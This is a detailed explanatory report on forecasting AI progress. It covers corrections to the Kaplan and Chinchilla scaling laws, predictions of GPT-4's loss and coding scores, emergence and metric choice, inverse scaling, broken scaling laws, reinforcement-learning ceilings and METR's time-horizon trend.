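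The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, a phase called warmup. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed less text than that in total, so they were still warming up when they should have finished training. This made them appear to need more data than they did. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

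Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the cause was instead the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Kaplan had used the same long schedule for every model. But correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result, close to 0.5, was obtained without lowering the learning rate at all. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule mattered little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a version of Hoffmann's explanation, attributing Kaplan's error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

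All three errors that Porian and colleagues identified have less effect on larger models. They distorted the results for the small models at the start of Kaplan's range, which changed the slope of the fitted line, much as an unusual model at the start of a period changes the slope of a compute trend. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model about five times larger.

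Kaplan and colleagues had also found that two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Their formula for loss as a function of compute had no equivalent of E, so the loss it predicted would eventually fall below what their formula for limited data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that this point was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, released four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which was already within that range.

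Leaving out E can also make the estimated slope too shallow. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it can make an exponent for the loss less than half its true value. Pearce and Song found the same problem in Kaplan's estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute.

### Refitting Chinchilla's data

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. Two compared models directly and gave 0.50 and 0.49. The third fitted the formula for the loss L and gave 0.46. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla used 20.

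In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced this disagreement to the fitting. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

The original search stopped too early because the software averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made further improvements appear negligible. A lead author of the Chinchilla paper confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text introduced another error, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set.

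The early stopping also explains why the published interval for a was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit on random subsets of the data and reported that the middle 80% of the estimates of a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. The search barely moved in any of the repeats, so the estimates could hardly differ. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

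The two fits are almost identical near the original data but differ far beyond it. The table uses the unrounded constants for the original fit and the best split of compute under each fit.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss at 10²¹ FLOP | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Loss at 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.76 | 1.86 |

At 10²¹ FLOP the two forecasts of loss differ by 0.01, which is about the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the chart. At 10²⁷ FLOP they differ by almost 0.1. The original fit reaches a loss of 1.86 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the other fit needs about 240 times as much compute.

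The Chinchilla analysis's guidance on how to divide compute has proved more reliable than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the analysis under a range of changes and confirmed that guidance.

### How the best ratio has moved

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it does not minimize the total compute needed to train and run a model that many people will use. Answering a question takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it.

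Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or just over 100 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would equal the extra compute used in training.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best use of the same compute would be a model of about 620 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula predicts only 0.001 lower loss for that model, because its predictions change very little near the optimum.

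The fitting method can also lead a developer to misjudge the best ratio. One common method is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not symmetrical, so the parabola's lowest point can differ from the true best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied this method to Meta's published data and found that it recommended too small a model. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget, or about $1.4 million.

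Mixture-of-experts models make the ratio of tokens to parameters ambiguous. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute depends on the active parameters, while their capacity also depends on the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted and 400 if only active ones are. Neither figure can be compared directly with Chinchilla's ratio of 20, because Chinchilla's constants come from models that use every parameter for every token.

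The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better data. Porian and colleagues could not reproduce that result on one of the same datasets, and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text. These changes in the best ratio do not show how much total compute a developer will use, a point on which some of the 2022 tournament's forecasters misread Chinchilla.

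### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

OpenAI used a simpler formula to predict the loss of GPT-4:

L = a × C^b + c,

where C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and b is negative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted it to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of those models used no more than about 2 × 10²¹.

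OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It measured the loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the predicted loss, though the company shows this only in a chart and gives no numerical error.

A company can choose whether to publish such a result, and may be less likely to if the prediction fails. Marin, a project that releases its models openly, avoided this problem by registering its forecast in advance. Its largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOP, and Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the forecast, made with 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing compute 300-fold to reach 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by about 16%, so an error of 0.2% is small even compared with the expected change.

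Scaling laws have also predicted loss outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a formula to training runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on particle-physics data. The formula predicted the losses of five larger models, trained using up to 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26%.

OpenAI's forecasters had an easier task than anyone forecasting the whole industry. OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 would use and had chosen its data, design and training method. It had also spent much of the project building training software that behaved predictably at different scales. If a method had worked on small models but failed on larger ones, OpenAI could have changed it before the main run. An outsider in 2020 would have had to guess all of this, as well as when the run would take place.

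### Equally good fits with different forecasts

A formula can fit small models well and still leave the loss at larger scales uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction and Meta's Llama 3 data. They then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and extended all the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

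Some of this spread came from poor searches for the best fit. On the four datasets, the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search would not remove all the ambiguity. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error whose compute estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

Marin's forecast also reached 300 times beyond its data and was accurate to 0.2%. The two results are compatible, partly because Mlodozeniec and Frei were looking for the extremes, not the typical error, and partly because they measured differences in compute, which look much larger than differences in loss. Most of a large model's loss is E, which training cannot reduce. In the Chinchilla example, an error of 1% in the total loss is about 8% of the part that training can reduce, and making up that difference would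 take about 1.6 times as much compute. A forecast can therefore look precise in loss while leaving a developer unsure how much compute to buy.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the form of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 high-compute training runs after fitting them only to runs that used less compute. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of about 2.3%, and its error was highest, at 3.5%, on models with close to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A new formula, in which the effects of model size and data interact, reduced the average error to 0.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a straight line on logarithmic axes would suggest, but their Chinchilla formula did not account for this.

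Chinchilla's formula also assumes that the model trains on each piece of text only once. When text is scarce, developers repeat it, and the model learns less from each repeat. Applying the formula to these runs means extrapolating to a situation that the original data did not include. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that covers repeated text and tests it on larger or longer runs left out of the fit.

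Careful small experiments can still be useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold for models with only a few million parameters when the training settings are well tuned, but warns against extrapolating them too freely. Porian and colleagues similarly used tuned small models to predict the best model size at Chinchilla's compute to within 15%.

### From compute to dates

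A scaling law relates loss to compute, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss also requires a forecast of compute growth. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss that training can reduce takes about 49 times as much compute. Reaching that level would take 2.4 years if training compute grows 5× a year, 3.5 years at 3× (the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra), and more than 11 years at 1.4×.

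An error in the compute trend therefore affects the predicted date much more than the predicted loss. Brockman's extrapolation of the 3.4-month doubling gave about 4,500 times the compute that GPT-4 used. In the refitted formula, that error lowers the predicted loss from 1.90 to 1.84, a difference of only 3%. But the same trend would have reached GPT-4's actual compute in late 2019, more than three years early. These losses are illustrative, since GPT-4 used different data and methods from Chinchilla.

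A fitted law also applies only to the training method it was fitted to. A better algorithm or better data changes the constants, and researchers can estimate the new ones only after they have the new method. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year while training compute grows 5× a year, the equivalent of the 49-fold increase takes 1.4 years instead of 2.4. The laws described here cover pre-training, so they leave out what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. A forecaster also needs a separate method to turn a predicted loss into a score on a task.

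## From training loss to performance on tasks

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, whereas most benchmarks count only fully correct answers. A benchmark score can therefore stay near zero and then rise quickly while the loss falls steadily.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model passes with probability p¹⁰.

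| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Pass rate (p¹⁰) | −log(pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1.1 |

A forecaster who had seen only the first three models and extended the last rise in the pass rate would predict about 7% at p = 0.9, a fifth of the true figure. Forecasts of the pass rate are also sensitive to errors in p. Near p = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in p changes the predicted pass rate by about four points.

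### Emergence and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the argument that a smooth improvement looks sudden if the metric behaves like xⁿ and researchers test only a few model sizes. The ten-step task is an example. Test size also matters. A model with p = 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting no answers right on a 100-question test, so its score would look the same as a much weaker model's.

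However, a smoother metric can hide a real jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

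*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, jumps even on the alternative metrics, so the choice of metric explains some emergence but not all of it. People who want to know whether a model can finish a ten-step task still need the pass rate, so a forecast on a smoother metric helps them only if they can convert it into a pass rate.

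### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI used a smoother metric to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The last column of the table above shows why the logarithm helps: it falls by similar steps as p rises, without the sudden change in the pass rate.

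OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It doesn't give figures for the errors.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast some abilities, but OpenAI made the forecast easier. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This leaves out the problems on which a new ability would first appear.

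The forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its average pass rate is 30%. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average logarithm is the same but the average pass rate is 50%.

### Forecasts from public models

Outsiders rarely have a series of small models trained the same way as a developer's large one. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen instead pooled public models from different developers and related their benchmark scores to training compute. But some developers get much better performance than others from the same compute, which complicates this approach.

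In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to remove this difference. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A weighted average of each model's scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such numbers accounted for about 97%. Within a family, this average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from the three numbers.

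They usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested it on the other 30. The curve predicted the stronger models well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction, even where the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone had much larger squared errors. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the usual compute limit for the fit.

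The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, using a curve fitted only to weaker models. But that test covered just two benchmarks, with one or two held-out models on each, and it used GPT-4's own scores on standard benchmarks, which aren't available before a model exists. Ruan and colleagues show that a model's results on simple tests predict its results on harder ones. Forecasting a future model's results would first require predicting its scores on the simple tests from its compute and its developer's efficiency, and errors in that step would carry over.

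Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoid this build-up of errors by predicting accuracy directly from compute. They fitted one power law from compute to the logarithm of accuracy, which extrapolated better than predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Their formula worked on several popular benchmarks when they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters and were trained on at most 350 billion tokens, so they used less than a five-hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

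### Multiple-choice questions and irregular tasks

Multiple-choice accuracy is difficult to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to how the score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of all the text it could produce. Dividing this by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest.

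On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the division, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which doesn't reduce each answer to right or wrong, did not restore the correlation.

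A larger model may give more probability to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the right option and 1% to the only wrong one, and a larger model gives them 4% and 6%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice as much probability. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and the overall loss gives little information about them.

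*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study each followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

They also found that details of an experiment can change the result. On one reading task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better at a given loss than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code. Of the ten tasks that two studies shared, three behaved differently from one study to the other. Performance on one of these, CommonsenseQA, changed direction in the first study and followed a clean curve in the second, though the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

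Lourie and colleagues based the 39% figure on existing data from two projects, so it doesn't measure the share of all abilities that anyone can predict. They acknowledged that better methods might overcome the problem. They also counted sudden S-shaped improvements as irregular, although Ruan's method predicted some of these. The usual curve from average loss to accuracy is too rigid, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a network to predict a model's scores from its loss on individual tokens and its earlier results.

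Task performance follows loss more regularly when the training data are held fixed or results are averaged over tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss corresponds closely to ability across different model sizes, designs and training settings, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against loss, even for models trained in different ways.

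Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks are each typically off by 15 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is off by about 2 points. Real errors are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller. An accurate forecast of a broad index is therefore weak evidence that a forecast of one dangerous or valuable ability will be accurate.

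### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organisers tested the tasks on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use when designing their tasks.

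In Hindsight Neglect, one winner, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. In a typical question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The right answer is that he should not have played, whatever the outcome. The question follows ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The answers in these examples are correct, but they also fit the wrong rule of judging a bet by its result.

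Smaller models guessed at random. From about 10²² FLOP, many models picked up the wrong rule and did worse than chance, but GPT-4 then did well. In Modus Tollens, another winning task, models had to accept a valid inference of the form "if P then Q; Q is false; so P is false". The table shows what someone extending the visible trend would have predicted at each stage.

| Task | Results so far | Extrapolation | Next result |
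|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | random guessing up to about 10²² FLOP | still random | below chance on many models |
| Hindsight Neglect | falling accuracy up to about 10²³ FLOP | almost always wrong | GPT-4 did well |
| Modus Tollens | small models almost always right | still right | larger models almost always wrong |
| Modus Tollens | larger models almost always wrong | still wrong | GPT-4 nearly perfect |
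| Prompt Injection | performance improving with scale | further improvement | performance got worse |

Every extrapolation in the table got the direction of change wrong. Modus Tollens is a somewhat extreme case because the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a small shift towards answering "No" could change the whole score.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute several of the reversals to a distractor, an easier task that resembles the intended one. In one example, the model must complete "a beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but fail to apply the "not", so they confidently choose "dog". A still more capable model may handle the negation and answer correctly. This suggests that performance can recover, but the explanation doesn't give the scale at which it will.

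Soon after the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on six of the eleven tasks, performance that had fallen with model size rose again in sufficiently large models. Including one solved example in the prompt made the trend on every task either U-shaped or flat. A forecast can therefore also fail because users change how they prompt the model.

The contest was a search for reversals, so it can't show how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea, finding that larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in the benchmarks it examined. Some problems would show this pattern by chance, but it held across four model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer, so the problem is not confined to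 training.

### Scaling laws with breaks

An ordinary power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so it can't describe a score that stays flat and then improves, or one that changes direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several straight lines with smooth bends. With one bend it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

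Here y is the error or another measure of performance, and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the starting level. The slope is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The break is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break adds a bracket with three more constants.

The formula can describe plateaus, sudden improvements and curves that rise before they fall. In tests on held-out larger scales, it extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of four simpler formulas. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so its extrapolations are better evidence for it than its close fits. But most of these tests used data from around a break, where the curve had already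 begun to bend.

But a break well beyond the data may be impossible to detect. Suppose error falls in proportion to x^(−0.1) until a sharp break (f = 0.2) at 10²⁴ FLOP, and to x^(−0.5) afterwards. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the error is about a sixth of what a forecast without the break would give. At 10²² FLOP, the curves with and without the break differ by less than one part in a hundred billion. No measurement of a language model is that precise, so the data fit equally well with a break at 10²⁴, a break at 10²⁵ or no break at all. If the break is very gradual (f = 1), the difference at 10²² FLOP is about 0.4%, which very careful measurements might detect.

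Caballero and colleagues found this limit in their own experiments. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if they included models trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415 examples. They concluded that unlimited training runs would not remove the limit when a break is sharp enough, and that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break far beyond the data.

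A forecaster can still allow for a later break in the trend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods give a single curve and proposes a Bayesian alternative that can express uncertainty about the curve. But when the data show no sign of such a break, the width of the forecast range depends on how common the forecaster assumes they are.

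### Reinforcement learning and a ceiling

Reinforcement learning improves how often a model solves problems, and a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is its ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

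The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. In the largest test, the researchers fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued to 100,000, measuring the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind used for pre-training, fitted to the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

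The result is impressive, but the forecast covered an easy-to-predict part of the curve. The published constants for this run, M = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70, give the following progress towards the ceiling.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

When the forecast began, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain, so the curve was bending towards its ceiling. In shorter tests, the researchers fitted the curve to 8,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 16,000. For the standard version of the method, those forecasts also began after the model had made about 90% of its possible gain.

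For extrapolation, the ceiling matters more than the early rate of improvement. A method that improves quickly at first can level off lower than a slower one, so ranking methods by short runs can give the wrong order. The ceiling also depends on the model and training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.71. Each gain exceeded the margin of error, which was about 0.02 based on three repeats of the same run. A plateau in one run therefore doesn't imply a plateau in AI progress, since developers keep changing the model and the method.

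The curve also holds only if training stays stable. The researchers' starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit, and the formula has no term for such a failure. Khatri and colleagues also predicted performance only on problems similar to those used in training. Results on a separate mathematics contest also improved, but with small batches they stopped improving early, while the pass rate on problems like the training ones kept rising.

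*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) questions whether forecasters can find the ceiling early enough to use it, arguing that they need runs long enough to approach saturation. Most of the paper's own runs covered only the early part of the curve. It found that pre-training loss, which is known before reinforcement learning begins, was a more useful predictor. Models with lower loss had higher pass rates after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the loss predicted these later pass rates better than it predicted the pass rates before reinforcement learning.

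*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Both fitted the observed data almost perfectly. Forecasts for up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

The two formulas diverge soon after that. Suppose a forecaster at the midpoint of Khatri's S-curve, where the model has made half its possible gain, extends the current slope in a straight line. At twice the compute, the line gives 79% of the possible gain and the S-curve 76%. At ten times the compute, the line gives 148% and the S-curve 98%. A check at twice the compute would hardly distinguish the formulas, although the straight line soon predicts more than the model can reach.

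Forecasts can reach further in some settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of game-playing programs in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, at up to a hundred times the compute. Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, were much easier to predict than average game scores. But Khatri and colleagues' longest extrapolation for a language model was less than threefold, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, whereas OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

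## The faster capability trend since 2024

Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict performance from compute, or they can plot the capabilities of the best models against their release dates and extend the line. Two series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are long enough for the second method. Both began growing faster in 2024, and forecasts based on their earlier growth were soon much too low.

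### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. To find how long a task takes people, it usually pays skilled professionals to try it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

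chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, but it can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew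 the project would probably be faster.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, using models that set a record when they came out.

### Eleven-fold or 64-fold growth in two years

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, in two years. If it doubles every four months, roughly the rate since 2024, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/4), or 64, over the same period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting date and the version of the task set.

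| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Two-year growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 13× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 48× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 300× |

The 2019 row for version 1.1 uses the old results for the three earliest models. For models since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which contains neither of the other two estimates in that column. The interval accounts for noise in the tasks and runs but not for the choice of time window, which affects the estimate more.

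A forecaster in early 2025 had some reason to prefer the slower rate. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR noted in its original report that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported this. Suppose six models come out at equal intervals over a year, and their horizons scatter around the trend line by half a doubling. If the fitted rate is three doublings a year, or one every four months, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year, which includes the old rate of 1.7.

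The later results were closer to the faster rate. The forecasts below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

| Model | Released | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
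| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 6.5 hours | about 26 hours | about a work week |

The Opus 4.6 figure is METR's corrected estimate, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Astra figure, which it attributes to The Information, and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of about six by September 2026, and the four-month forecast by a factor of about 1.5.

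### Changes to the task set

Part of the speed-up came from a change in how METR measured horizons. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

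Costa's conversion factor of 1.21 between the two versions accounts for nearly all of the difference in their doubling times since 2023. Dividing 165 days by 1.21 gives about 137, close to METR's 131, and dividing 109 days by the same factor gives 90, close to 89. The factor stays between 1.13 and 1.28 whichever one of the seven systems Costa leaves out. But a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only a difference of about 25% or more in growth rates. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 systems.

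Linking two benchmarks is harder still. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98, so progress looked about equally fast on both. On raw percentages the slope was 1.31, so progress looked faster on MMLU-Pro.

The tasks also became too short for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one error in the curve fitting lowered recent models'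 horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The time a task takes humans may not be an even scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The record horizon crossed this easier range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, which probably made growth in 2024 look faster than the gain in ability. But this can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the horizon still doubled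 every 3.7 months.

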